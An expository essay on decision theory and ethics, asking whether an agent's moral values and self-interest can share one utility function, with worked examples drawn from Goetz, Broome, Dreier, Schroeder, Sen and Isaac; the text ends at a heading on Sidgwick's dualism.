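# Moral values and self-interest in one utility function

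## What a utility function is, and the proposal to put morality in it

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should fit with its beliefs and desires. Its central tool is the utility function, which represents the agent's preferences by assigning higher numbers to the outcomes it prefers. People who use the theory often talk as if the numbers measured the agent's own advantage. Morality then looks like a separate requirement, outside the calculation, to give up some of that advantage. Some writers think this picture is mistaken. They put an agent's moral values in the utility function with everything else it cares about, so that one rule of choice settles what is right and what is advantageous together. Others think that combining them loses something. Much of the dispute is about what the numbers mean, which is less than people tend to suppose.

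### Preferences, lotteries and four axioms

To prefer one option to another is to consider it more desirable or more worth choosing. Most philosophers use the word this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), while many economists identify preference with choice, so that whatever you pick is by definition what you preferred. An outcome is everything that would be true if the agent did a certain act, and it may include the act itself. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to agents who must supply their own probabilities. He took an outcome to cover everything the agent cares about, as Buchak points out in *Decision Theory*. A lottery is an option that yields one outcome or another with stated probabilities.

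Lotteries matter because a ranking alone doesn't show how far apart the options are for you. Suppose you rank a holiday in Amsterdam below one in Bangkok, and Bangkok below Cardiff. Bangkok might be nearly as good as Cardiff for you, or barely better than Amsterdam, and the ranking would be the same. To find out, we can offer you a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes, and raise the chance of Cardiff until you are indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok for certain. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, then on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. This is also the lottery's expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its probability.

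The procedure assumes that you value lotteries by their expected utility, which is a strong assumption. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that it holds if and only if your preferences satisfy four axioms.

1. Completeness: the agent can compare any two options. It prefers one of them, or it is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
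3. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. So no outcome is so terrible that the agent would refuse every gamble containing it, however tiny the chance, when the likely result is a small improvement.
4. Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when you mix both with the same chance of some third outcome C.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function exists such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. An agent that satisfies the axioms behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of some quantity, called utility, but it does not have to calculate that value.

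The function is not quite unique, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each gives a new function that represents the same preferences. Eggleston's *Decision Theory* (2017) gives the example of a public-health doctor who can treat an outbreak with a conventional antibiotic, which will certainly eradicate part of the disease, or with an experimental one, which has a 30 percent chance of eradicating all of it and a 70 percent chance of doing nothing. Complete eradication improves on partial eradication by three times as much as partial eradication improves on no change, so utilities of 5, 2 and 1 fit. The conventional drug scores 2 and the experimental one 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2. Utilities of 27, 21 and 19 fit equally well, because the ratio between the gaps is the same. The scores become 21 and 21.4, so the experimental drug still scores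 higher. The zero and the size of the unit are conventions, as on a thermometer, so Buchak does not count the zero point as a "real" fact about the agent.

All of the axioms can be disputed. Transitivity has perhaps the best defence. If you like B at least as much as A and C at least as much as B, yet strictly prefer A to C, a trader can swap your A for B and your B for C, then charge you to swap C for A, and repeat the cycle. Completeness is harder to defend. It is not obvious that you must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One objection to continuity is that many people say they would accept no chance of losing their lives for $10, though the same people would presumably cross a road to pick up a $10 note.

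The French economist Maurice Allais identified a problem with independence. Suppose one of a hundred numbered tickets will be drawn at random. Many people would rather have $2,400 for certain than a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. If tickets 35 to 100 instead pay nothing under either option, many of the same people switch to the gamble, even though the change affects both options equally. No utility function over sums of money can represent both preferences as maximizing expected utility.

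### Two meanings of "utility"

The doctor's utilities in Eggleston's example measure how good it is for a disease to disappear. They have nothing to do with the doctor's salary or peace of mind. This is a proper use of utilities, but the word "utility" makes it easy to assume that they measure the doctor's own interests.

Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, distinguishes two senses of "utility" that economists conflate. When they judge policies, economists often write the value of a state of affairs as a function of people's utilities, where a person's utility is how well their life goes. In the theory of consumers, markets and games, utility is the value of a function that represents a person's preferences. In this sense, a person by definition gets more utility from one thing than from another if and only if they prefer it, whether or not it is good for them. Broome would like everyone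 to stop using the word in the first sense, since English already has "good" and "wellbeing". In what follows, "utility" always has the second sense.

Broome also thinks the numbers would not measure welfare properly even for someone who cared only about welfare. Suppose the goodness of your day for you depends only on how many hours you spend on philosophy. If utility measured goodness directly, a certain hour would be as good for you as a coin toss between two hours and none. But you might reasonably prefer the certain hour. Your utility then rises less from the second hour than from the first, so it reflects your attitude to risk as well as the good you get. The economist Kenneth Arrow had made this point by 1951, observing that one could replace von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale with its square, describe people as maximizing the expected square root, and lose only convenience. John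 Harsanyi, another economist, held instead that the scale shows how much importance people attach to their various goals, and so has a proper place in ethics. Broome thinks Harsanyi misread a technical term, but grants that Harsanyi's own work contains a better argument for the conclusion.

A high utility for a generous act means that the agent favours it, but not necessarily that the agent is better off for it. The economist Amartya Sen famously criticised the confusion of the two. Eggleston observes that decision theory usually starts from self-interest or well-being and that philosophers typically treat moral philosophy as a separate field. This is a habit of the people who apply the theory, since the four axioms constrain the pattern of an agent's preferences but not their content.

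### Self-interest

Putting moral values and self-interest in one utility function requires a separate definition of self-interest. Here it means what is good for the agent over its whole life. Philosophers call this "prudence", which can mislead, because most people take the word to mean caution and economists use it for the tendency to save more when future income is uncertain. Brown's *A Plea for Prudence*, a review of two books on the subject, describes the philosophers' sense as a standpoint whose evaluations depend on what is good and bad for us. A prudent act in this sense may be reckless by ordinary standards, if it makes the agent's life go best.

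The reference to a whole life matters because a person's preferences can change over time. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, describes a man who achieves everything he aimed at in his youth and then, in old age, looks back on it all with disgust. The old man considers wasted a life that his younger self would have called a success. Bricker thinks a theory of prudence has to combine the rankings of earlier and later selves into one timeless ranking. If Bricker is right, self-interest already combines different rankings before morality is added.

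Bricker defines a prudent person as one who acts to get what he wants, has wanted or will want. By this definition, someone whose lifelong wish is that strangers not starve acts prudently when he feeds them, so his self-interest already includes the moral value. Anyone who adds moral value to self-interest must therefore define self-interest more narrowly to avoid counting the same thing twice.

### The proposal

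Phil Goetz argued for a single function in *Morality is not about willpower*, an essay on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality. He rejected the idea that people have selfish desires and that being good means having the strength to override them. "Your ethics is part of your utility function," he wrote. He held that every normal person has a personal morality, which affects decisions the same way a taste in food or art does. Because moral, aesthetic and sensual preferences all seem to add up, with none reliably outweighing the others, he concluded that one model is enough, in which "values of all types go in, and a single utility comes out."

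Goetz argued against keeping separate selfish and altruistic utility functions. The purpose of a utility function is to put all possible outcomes in order, he replied to Eliezer Yudkowsky, and two functions yield no such order: "Having two utility functions is like having no utility function at all." Yudkowsky, whose essays shaped the forum, had advised people to buy warm feelings and effective good deeds separately, which on the surface looks like advice to satisfy two functions side by side. Goetz accepted that selfish and altruistic preferences are different natural categories, but one function can include both. He thought that even altruistic preferences contain the word "I", since a person may want to help an old lady across the street and take no satisfaction in hiring somebody to do it.

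Goetz also distinguished morality from disguised self-interest. If people left some pie for others because they feared disapproval or punishment, Goetz argued, their morals would "vanish when no one is looking", whereas normal people's morals stay in force.

The proposal makes two claims that need different support. The first is that a single function can represent all of a person's conduct, including moral conduct. Goetz defended it by treating utility functions as models that we fit to behaviour, and he added that with enough parameters the fit can be as close as you like. This makes the claim hard to refute but also uninformative, since a model that could fit any conduct tells us little about how a particular person decides. The second claim, a psychological one, is that moral motives work in the mind much as other tastes do. For this he offered introspection and everyday observation,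 such as his own experience that acting against his ethics took more willpower than acting on them. A reader replied that about half the time he pirates an expensive album and feels bad, and about half the time he pays and does not enjoy paying. He asked what he was doing when he paid, if not using willpower. The even split fits Goetz's view that such struggles show a person wants both things about equally. The reader's lack of enjoyment when he pays fits less well with Goetz's view that behaving morally feels good.

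Philosophers have a version of the same disagreement, but they frame it in terms of reasons, while Goetz spoke of preferences. According to Brown, normative pluralists hold that morality and prudence are separate standpoints, each with its own verdicts, and that a person deciding what to do must weigh the verdicts against each other. Monists hold that there is only one standpoint, practical reason, within which a person weighs moral and prudential considerations directly. Brown objects that both of the books under review assume pluralism without argument, though he does not try to refute it.

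### A reply that failed to satisfy

An exchange in LessWrong's *January 1-14, 2012 Open Thread* (2012) shows the unease that a single utility function can cause. One commenter had the intuition that morality is more than game theory, the branch of decision theory about agents whose results depend on one another's choices. Another answered that morality is a goal, like making paperclips, and that goals do not follow from game theory. The first commenter accepted this but still thought that moral theories commonly require decisions that go against game theory. He then gave the standard response himself, which is that game theory is about maximizing utility, so if its recommendations conflict with your values, you have miscalculated your utility function. Including those values in the payoffs removes the conflict. "I find this answer unsatisfying," he wrote, "but I'm not sure if the dissatisfaction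 is rational."

The standard response is correct about representation. If your preferences, taking into account everything you care about, satisfy the axioms, then utilities can be assigned so that the act you prefer ranks highest. If a payoff table ranks another act higher, its numbers are wrong, usually because they are amounts of money or years in prison rather than utilities. But this doesn't help somebody who is unsure what to do, because it doesn't specify the right payoffs. If they can find the payoffs only by first deciding which act they prefer, the calculation can't guide that decision.

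When asked for an example, the commenter described a stranded traveller who has promised to pay a driver for a rescue and, once safe in the city, could leave without paying. The other participant thought that, in principle, a few value choices would settle such cases, mainly how much to weigh value to oneself against value to the rest of the world. In practice, people cannot estimate the effects of their acts well enough, so they rely on many separate value choices, such as how keeping a commitment compares with ignoring it. The more of these choices a person makes, the more likely it is that two of them will conflict.

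### The wallet

In a simple example of the few-choices version, somebody finds a wallet in an empty street and can keep it or return it. Nobody has seen it happen and nobody will find out, so reputation and punishment don't affect the choice. Let *s* be the self-interest an act serves, *m* its moral value and *w* the weight, meaning how much self-interest one unit of moral value is worth. The combined function is U = s + w·m.

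| Act | Self-interest (*s*) | Moral value (*m*) | U = s + w·m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the wallet | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Return the wallet | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000*w* |

The finder returns the wallet when 1,000*w* is greater than 400, so *w* must exceed 0.4. If *w* is 0.3, returning it has a utility of only 300, and the finder keeps it. Expected utility accounts for risk. If the wallet has only an even chance of reaching its owner, and returning it has moral value only if it gets there, the expected utility of returning it is 500*w*, and *w* must exceed 0.8.

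The figure of 0.4 depends on the units used for moral value. If all moral values are multiplied by ten, so that returning the wallet rates 100, the threshold becomes 4, even though the finder's character has not changed. It is hard to explain where the weight comes from, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not provide an explanation.

The wallet case also tests Goetz's remark that two functions amount to none. Without a weight, the finder has one ranking that puts keeping the wallet first and another that puts returning it first. Neither act ranks higher on both, so the rankings don't determine a choice. The finder's preferences are therefore incomplete, but that is milder than having none, because an act that ranked higher on both would still be preferred. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness. The usual requirement, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy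 traces to Richard Jeffrey, is only that an agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without breaking the other rules. Any positive weight would fill the finder's gaps, but weights of 0.1 and 10 lead to opposite choices about the wallet. Goetz is right that the finder needs something besides the two rankings, but a weighted sum is not the only candidate.

Writers who keep morality and self-interest apart have proposed three other views. A dual-ranking theory keeps both rankings and adds a rule that uses them to decide which acts are permitted. A theory of moral limits rules out "keep the wallet" before the finder chooses among the remaining options out of self-interest. *Methods of Ethics* similarly interprets common-sense morality as allowing people to pursue their own happiness within the limits set by their other duties. On the last view, the finder's final goals are all moral, and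 the 400 counts only as a means to whatever good the finder could do with it.

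## Writing moral values into the outcomes

In the wallet example, returning the wallet had a moral value of 1,000, but there was no explanation of what the number represented. It might represent the owner's relief at getting the wallet back, the fact that keeping it would be theft, or the finder's concern not to be a thief, which is usually stronger than a person's concern about thefts by strangers. These moral views are represented by different terms in the utility function, and the terms behave differently.

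### Other people's welfare

The simplest moral term adds what is good for somebody else. Suppose Ann has a concert ticket that is worth 10 to her and would be worth 30 to her friend Ben. Let s₁ be Ann's self-interest, s₂ Ben's, and *a* the weight she gives to his. (The formula assumes that the two scales share a unit, which the axioms don't guarantee.)

U₁ = s₁ + a·s₂

Ann's utility is 10 if she keeps the ticket and 30*a* if she gives it to Ben, so she gives it away when *a* is above 1/3. We can add a term for each additional person. If Ann gives everybody a weight of 1, she ranks outcomes by total welfare, as a utilitarian would.

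In this formula Ann cares about how well Ben's life goes for him. Friends often care about more than that. Ann may want Ben to get whatever he wants, all things considered, and one of the things Ben wants may be that Ann gets what she wants. Then her utility contains his, and his contains hers:

U₁ = s₁ + a·U₂

U₂ = s₂ + a·U₁

The philosopher David Estlund wrote about this kind of relationship in *Mutual Benevolence and the Theory of Happiness* (1990), and the economist Theodore Bergstrom has studied whole systems of benevolent utility functions. The definitions look circular, but for two people the algebra is short. Put the second formula in place of U₂ in the first:

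U₁ = s₁ + a·(s₂ + a·U₁) = s₁ + a·s₂ + a²·U₁

Then collect the U₁ terms, which gives (1 − a²)·U₁ = s₁ + a·s₂, and divide:

U₁ = (s₁ + a·s₂) / (1 − a²)

With *a* at 0.5, keeping the ticket now gives Ann a utility of 10/0.75, or about 13.3, and giving it away gives her 15/0.75, or 20. She makes the same choice as she would without the loop, because the loop only divides her utilities by a constant, and the unit of a utility scale is a convention.

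The weight *a* has to be below 1 because Ann's and Ben's utilities each depend on the other. One unit of self-interest for Ann raises her own utility by 1, which raises Ben's by *a*, which raises Ann's by a further a², and so on. Her total gain is 1 + a² + a⁴ + …, which converges to 1/(1 − a²) only if *a* is less than 1. If *a* is exactly 1, the two formulas become U₁ = s₁ + U₂ and U₂ = s₂ + U₁, which contradict each other unless s₁ and s₂ add up to zero. If *a* is above 1, the formulas still have a solution, but it makes no sense. At *a* = 2, for example, the denominator is −3, so every benefit to Ann or Ben lowers the utility of both, even though each gives the other's utility a positive weight.

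With three people, the loop does affect choices. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cath each give a weight of 0.4 to each other's utility. When something good happens to Ben, Ann is pleased for him and also for Cath, who is pleased for Ben. Solving the three equations shows that Ann treats a unit of Ben's self-interest as worth two-thirds of a unit of her own, rather than 0.4. The limit on *a* also gets tighter as the group grows. If all *n* people use the same weight, *a* must be less than 1/(n − 1), which is 0.1 for a group of eleven.

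Algebra also shows that, within this limit, nobody in the group can care about another member's interests as much as her own. This is a problem for a moral term, since many moralists recommend caring about both equally. The simpler formula, where Ann's moral term contains Ben's self-interest instead of his utility, avoids this problem. She can then set *a* at 1, or at 10, without contradiction. She has to ignore Ben's kindness towards her when she decides how kind to be to him, but this seems right, since otherwise she would count her own interests a second time through his concern for them.

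### Features of the act itself

Many moral rules are not directly about anybody's welfare. Suppose Ann has promised to help a neighbour move house on Saturday, and a colleague then offers her a day's sailing that would be worth 50 more to her. Let *b* be 1 if Ann breaks a promise in the outcome and 0 if she doesn't, and let *c* be how much this matters to her:

U = s − c·b

If *c* is 80, going sailing has a utility of 50 − 80 = −30 and helping the neighbour has a utility of 0, so Ann keeps her promise. She would break it if the day's sailing were worth more than 80. A large enough benefit can outweigh any finite *c*, so no finite *c* amounts to an absolute prohibition.

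We can write this term only if the outcome of an act includes the act. Utilitarians usually counted only what an act causes, because that is all that affects how much pleasure there is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, the broader notion of an outcome is now standard. Baumann's *Going Algorithmic* compares two ways philosophers have justified it. In 1966 Andrew Oldenquist tried to broaden the notion of a causal consequence. He described lying as a consequence of speaking in a certain way, and speaking as a consequence of certain intentions and bodily movements. John Atwell objected that this misdescribes moral action. When a student cheats in an exam by writing answers on cards and looking at them, the cheating is not a further event caused by the writing and looking. Baumann thinks Oldenquist in effect changed the meaning of "consequence".

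The philosopher Jamie Dreier took the other approach, and most of his successors have followed him. He compared a moral agent to someone who practises her badminton serve. She may value practice both for the fitness and accuracy it causes and as part of a good life. Similarly, one consequence of my lying is that I have told a lie, though my lying didn't cause that. Dreier called this a "constitutive consequence".

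Nida-Rümelin (2005), in *Entscheidungstheorie und Ethik*, describes an agent who can do *u*, *v* or *w*, which are certain to lead to the states of the world *x*, *y* and *z*. She prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*. But *u* is an act of stealing, and she is a deontologist, someone who thinks that certain acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. So she does *v*. If we identify each act with the state it leads to, she has chosen *y* over *x* while preferring *x* to *y*, and we have to call her irrational. Nida-Rümelin considers this unacceptable. The agent's rankings of states and of acts are each consistent, and merely differ from each other. He concludes that a deontologist can satisfy the axioms of decision theory and maximize "subjective value", provided that the value attaches to acts and not just to their results.

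Writing the theft into the outcome replaces *x* with "*x*, and I stole to get it". The agent ranks this below *y*, so she makes the same choice, but she has to describe her situation differently. Nida-Rümelin's agent can say that stealing would have led to a better state of the world and that she was right not to steal. If the theft is part of the outcome, she has to say that stealing would have led to a worse outcome, at least by her own ranking.

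### Abe's promise

The term for broken promises could count everyone's or only the agent's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case where this matters. Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from each breaking a promise, but only by breaking one of his own. The promises are equally important, and nothing else is at stake. Most people think Abe should keep his promise. But a function that counts every broken promise equally favours breaking it, because two broken promises are worse than one.

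| What Abe does | Who breaks a promise | Every broken promise counts −100 | Abe's own counts −300, others' −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps his promise | Bert and Carl | −200 | −200 |
| Breaks his promise | Abe | −100 | −300 |

Declaring Abe's promises more important than other people's doesn't fix this, as Baumann points out. If everybody used that ranking, Bert would have to break his own promise whenever this helped Abe to keep one. We want Abe to give special weight to Abe's promises and Bert to Bert's. No single ranking for everybody can do that, so each agent needs their own. This is agent-relative value, which formalizes Goetz's remark that our preferences about good deeds contain the word "I".

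An outcome can be better relative to Abe without being good for Abe. Keeping the promise may be tedious and expensive, and it may bring him no benefit. The penalty of 300 therefore belongs to his moral term, not to his self-interest.

With the multiplier of three in the table, the function favours Abe keeping his promise if breaking it would prevent two other people from breaking theirs, but not if it would prevent four. In the second case, keeping his promise scores −400 and breaking it scores −300. The function also favours Abe breaking one promise today to stop himself from breaking two next year, because all three promises are his and each counts −300. Many deontologists would reject this too. To agree with them, Abe must give extra weight to what he does *now*, which makes the ranking relative to times as well as to agents.

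By this stage the function can look like a series of ad hoc fixes. Its defenders usually reply that people have a special responsibility for their own conduct. Abe can reasonably blame himself more for breaking his own promise than for failing to stop two other people from breaking theirs, so he can reasonably prefer the outcome in which they break their promises to the one in which he breaks his. Many people who reject consequentialism would agree with that much.

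Christopher Howard thinks the agent-relative term gives the wrong reason not to kill. Suppose the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. Howard says that if killing the sixth is wrong, it is wrong because of that person's value. The agent-relative term instead appeals to your preference not to kill anyone yourself, which looks self-indulgent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the victim's claim to respect can be the reason you ought to prefer not to kill, and this preference can then determine how the outcomes are ranked. This answer seems fair within a theory about what people ought to prefer, but the −300 in the table would be the same whichever explanation were true.

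### Dreier's recipe

Dreier generalized these moves in 1993. He suggested taking whatever features of an act matter according to a moral theory and counting them among the act's consequences. A rule against breaking promises, for example, becomes the claim "that a promise has been broken is a bad consequence". Philosophers call this consequentializing the theory, because the result looks like consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends entirely on how its outcome ranks against the alternatives.

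There is also a mechanical version, which Douglas Portmore named the Footian Procedure after the philosopher Philippa Foot.

1. List the acts available to the agent and note which of them are permissible according to the theory.
2. Rank the outcome of every permissible act above the outcome of every impermissible one.
3. If some acts are morally better than others according to the theory, rank their outcomes higher to the same degree.

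We can consequentialize a moral theory by ranking outcomes so that the rule "do nothing whose outcome ranks below that of another available act" gives the same verdicts as the theory. For example, one view holds that an act is right if it accords with God's will, and that God wills us to keep the Ten Commandments. To consequentialize this view, we rank every outcome in which the agent breaks no commandment above every outcome in which she breaks one. Murder is still wrong, but the reason is now the rank of its outcome rather than God's will.

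The procedure needs the verdicts as inputs, so it has the same difficulty that the LessWrong commenter had with payoffs. It may also fail for some theories. Campbell Brown pointed out that some philosophers believe in moral dilemmas, where every available act is wrong. In an ordinary ranking of a few outcomes, at least one has nothing above it, so at least one act is permissible. Martin Peterson suggested a cyclical ranking in which A's outcome beats B's, B's beats C's and C's beats A's, so that every act has a better alternative. A utility function can't represent this ranking, because A's number would have to be higher than itself. Dreier prefers to say that a theory with dilemmas is implausible. Acts that are permitted but not best are also a problem, and some philosophers use two rankings to represent them.

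Rankings of outcomes can also be translated into theories of duty. Portmore observes that a Kantian could adopt all of utilitarianism's verdicts by insisting that we treat humanity as an end in itself exactly when we maximize total utility, giving everybody's interests equal consideration. Benjamin Sachs proposed a cruder translation, a list of commands with one entry for each case ("don't kill Jones"). Shelly Kagan had already compared such a list to a shopping list, and Baumann agrees that it hardly looks like a moral theory, though he thinks deontologists have better ways to do the translation, such as using duties that can outweigh one another. If we can turn most theories into rankings of outcomes and most rankings of outcomes into theories of duty, the existence of a translation is no evidence that morality is really about outcomes.

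### Schroeder's objections

In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. Andrew Schroeder grants for the sake of argument that the recipe always works and asks why anyone should use it. He finds that its advocates have given different reasons, some of which conflict.

Portmore's reason is that consequentialism contains an attractive idea, roughly that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome. Utilitarians accept this idea but reach repugnant verdicts, while their opponents reach better verdicts but give up the idea. With the recipe we can keep the idea and reach the better verdicts. Schroeder replies that we may lose something just as attractive. Frances Kamm, for instance, explains the wrongness of killing one person to save several by saying that persons are inviolable. We can cause somebody to suffer a violation, but no act changes whether that person has the status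 of being inviolable, so no outcome contains more inviolability than another. We can only add a penalty for each violation, and that expresses a different value. The penalties can also be hard to believe. To reproduce a strict rule against lying, I must count my lie today as many times worse than your lie, or than my own lie tomorrow, though the lies may be otherwise alike. Schroeder's point is that Portmore's argument depends on weighing intuitions, which a committed deontologist may weigh differently. He doesn't claim to have refuted it.

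Dreier's later reason is more ambitious. He thinks a moral theory and its consequentialized version are the same theory in different notation, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. If you say equality makes acts right, and I say equality makes outcomes good and therefore makes acts right, Dreier sees no real disagreement between us. He suspects that our ordinary notion of a good outcome has too little content of its own to be distinguished from the notion of what we should choose.

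If Dreier is right about this, Portmore's attractive idea is empty, because "It is permissible to bring about the best outcome" would mean only that it is permissible to do what is most worth choosing. The consequentialized theory also can't be more plausible than the original if they are the same theory. So the two arguments are incompatible, which Schroeder says people on both sides of the debate had failed to notice.

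Schroeder also thinks Dreier is wrong, and his argument uses a view that Robert Nozick once described. On this view we should maximize the happiness of all living beings, but we may never use or sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and one creature's gain can make up for another's loss, but under the rule about human beings an act is either permitted or forbidden. Someone who holds this view has a good reason to use "goodness" for happiness alone, and to say that goodness is one of two things that make an act worth choosing.

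Such a person can also recognize acts that are wrong even though their results are better than those of the permissible alternatives. Many deontologists would say this of a doctor who secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes, or a lawyer who tricks a dying billionaire into leaving her fortune to a good cause. In a single ranking, these acts appear, at best, just below the least good permissible act. Giving slightly too little to charity would rank there too, but the cases don't seem alike.

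This objection applies directly to a combined function, though perhaps with less force than Schroeder suggests. The difference between the doctor and the stingy donor is lost in the total but still visible in the separate terms. The doctor's act scores very well on welfare and very badly on respect for parents' wishes, while the donor's falls a little short, and only on welfare. Schroeder admits that one can go back to the uncombined rankings, but doubts that people do so once they have a single number.

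### Could any choice fail to fit?

The recipe works because we can describe an outcome as including the act, its motive, who did it and when. If we can include anything in the description, every choice maximizes some utility function, and the recipe can fit any conduct, as Goetz's models can.

Amartya Sen's work on menus shows how the problem arises. The usual test for whether choices could come from a stable ranking is Property α, which requires that an option chosen from a set is still chosen when other options are removed. For example, someone who picks a runner from Leeds as the best in the country must also pick her as the best in Leeds. Sen imagined a person who thinks it rude to take the largest piece of cake and so always takes the second largest. Offered pieces of 100, 80 and 60 grams, she takes the 80. If somebody else has already eaten the 100-gram piece, she takes the 60. She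 chose 80 from the larger set but not from the smaller one, which violates Property α. No utility function over pieces of cake can represent her, because 80 grams would have to rank both above and below 60. She still knows what she wants, but her preferences depend on the menu, because whether a piece is the largest depends on what else is offered.

A moral term in the utility function can account for her manners. Suppose her utility is the weight of the piece in grams, minus 50 if it is the largest on offer. If the pieces weigh 100, 80 and 60 grams, the scores are 50, 80 and 60, so she takes the 80-gram piece. Without the 100-gram piece, the scores are 30 and 60, so she takes the 60-gram piece. The function fits both choices. But if the only pieces weigh 100 and 20 grams, the scores are 50 and 20, so the function predicts that she takes the largest, which Sen's character never would. An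 experiment could therefore show whether a person weighs rudeness against the size of the piece or rules it out.

Isaac (1995), in *Morality, Maximization, and Economic Behavior*, discusses the cake case and notes where this method stops helping. We can write a person's utility as U(a; e), where *a* is the act and *e* is the environment in which she chooses, including its social norms. But the formula is not much use if the environment has to include the menu. "80 grams out of three pieces" and "80 grams out of two" are then different options. No option appears on two menus, so nobody can violate Property α. We can remove Allais's problem in the same way. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is arguably worse than winning nothing when no certain prize was available. If we count these as different outcomes, the popular pair of choices breaks no axiom.

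Readers of *Morality is not about willpower* argued about a more extreme version. One claimed that a utility function can fit even irrational behaviour if it depends on time in the right way, and gave the example of a strong preference for sneezing at 3:15:03 p.m. on 8 October 2011. Another replied that this was the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, named after a marksman who shoots at a barn and then paints a target round the holes. If we label whatever a system does 1 and whatever it doesn't do 0, we learn nothing about the system, since we could just as well give a rock a utility of 1 for lying still and 0 for leaping into the air.

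The first reader conceded that such functions are ridiculous but thought they didn't matter, because they show only that *some* function always fits. The reader argued that the simplest function that fits a person is quite different, because people mostly act for purposes we can understand. This seems the best reply available, but it changes the claim. The interesting claim is now that a *simple* function fits a person well, which might be false.

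The critic added that a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function must also score lotteries. An even chance of an outcome scored 1 and an outcome scored 0 must score 0.5, so the sharpshooter's labels imply claims about gambles, which the person's behaviour could contradict. This is correct for a fixed list of outcomes, but a defender can write the gamble into the description of the outcome, and then the person's behaviour can no longer contradict the labels.

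So we need some limit on which differences between outcomes may count. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome proposed that we treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Good manners arguably give the cake-eater a reason to prefer a piece when it is the second-largest of three to the same piece when it is the largest of two, so we may distinguish these outcomes, and her choices are consistent. Suppose instead that somebody takes the 80-gram piece when the number of pieces is odd and the 60-gram piece when it is even, and has no reason for this. Then we may not distinguish his outcomes by the number of pieces, so he violates Property α.

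With Broome's limit in place, the axioms exclude some behaviour again. But we have to judge which preferences are rational before we can apply the axioms, and many economists and followers of Hume deny that reason restricts what people may prefer. For a combined function, Broome's rule also can't settle whether it matters *who* broke the promise. Abe and a utilitarian disagree about this, and each will apply the rule according to his own view of what gives people reasons.

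### Usefulness without explanation

A model of a moral theory can be useful even if it doesn't explain why people act on the theory. Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele built decision-theoretic models of deontology and virtue ethics, and admitted that the models "either misrepresent or make opaque" the reasons that such agents would give. They built them because most moral rules don't specify what to do under risk, and a rule written into a utility function has to be combined with probabilities. The deontologist Seth Lazar consequentializes his own theory for the same reason. He turns its verdicts for cases where the agent knows all the facts into a ranking, then uses decision theory to extend them to cases where she doesn't.

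One of Goetz's readers took a similar view of models, using an example from Tim van Gelder. Engineers once had to keep the flywheel of a steam engine turning at a constant speed. A device could measure the speed, compare it with a target and calculate how far to adjust the valve. Engineers instead used a centrifugal governor, which regulates the engine without symbols or calculations. The reader wanted whichever model was most useful and least likely to mislead our intuitions, and he thought utility functions were sometimes appropriate and sometimes not.

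Schroeder doubts that the benefits are as large as people claim, and points out that they come with a drawback. Colyvan and his colleagues ask how a deontologist would rank an act that has an equal chance of fulfilling an obligation and of being morally neutral. A Kantian may find that the question makes no sense, because in Kant's ethics we judge an act by the agent's principle, which is the same however things turn out. Schroeder also gives an example from public health, where economists who compare the cost-effectiveness of treatments could include a term for how fairly the benefits are distributed. Most of them agree that distribution matters, but the simplest version of the model has no such term and they rarely add one, so decision-makers don't always realize that the figures they get leave out fairness. A combined function carries the same risk, since a value that is awkward to write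 down can easily end up with a weight of zero. Schroeder finds Lazar's limited use of the method more promising.

Isaac defends a single utility function as a tool for economists, against the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and others who wanted a separate utility for morality. He calls a function that includes moral values "extended utility". His opponents complain that it conceals the conflict between duty and desire. Isaac answers that people also feel torn between a relaxing holiday and an exciting one, and nobody proposes a separate utility for each. His more important answer is that anybody who wants to predict what people do has to explain how their conflicts end. Etzioni wrote that people seek a "balance" between their moral commitments and their pleasures. Isaac replies that if they strike this balance consistently, an extended utility function can describe it, and if they don't, a second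 utility won't help without a theory of how the two interact.

Isaac is less sympathetic to the complaint that a single function turns morality into selfishness. This complaint again rests on confusing what people favour with what benefits them. He suggests that anyone who dislikes the word "utility" could say "balancing function" instead without changing the mathematics.

Isaac's argument assumes that people resolve their conflicts consistently, which he treats as an empirical question. It may well be false of people who follow a rule out of habit, without looking at the circumstances. He also thinks that maximization is not a theory by itself, because it predicts something only when we restrict what may go into the function. The economist Francis Edgeworth imposed a very strict restriction in 1881, when he made it the first principle of economics that every agent acts only from self-interest.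 Isaac sees the appeal of this but thinks the evidence is against it. American consumers, for example, have stopped buying certain beers, fruit and newspapers because of news about how the producers treated their workers.

He recommends parsimony in place of Edgeworth's restriction. For example, people tip in restaurants they will never visit again. We could explain this by assuming they have a taste for tipping, but that would explain nothing else. If we assume instead that they have a taste for fair exchange, that taste should also affect how they deal with employers, neighbours and shopkeepers, which we can check.

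## Weighing moral value against self-interest on one scale

The formula U = s + w·m assumes a rate of exchange between moral value and self-interest. However we define *m*, the finder of the wallet still has to know how much of it would equal a gain of 400 for himself. In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick reluctantly concluded that reason may not provide such a rate.

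### Sidgwick's dualism

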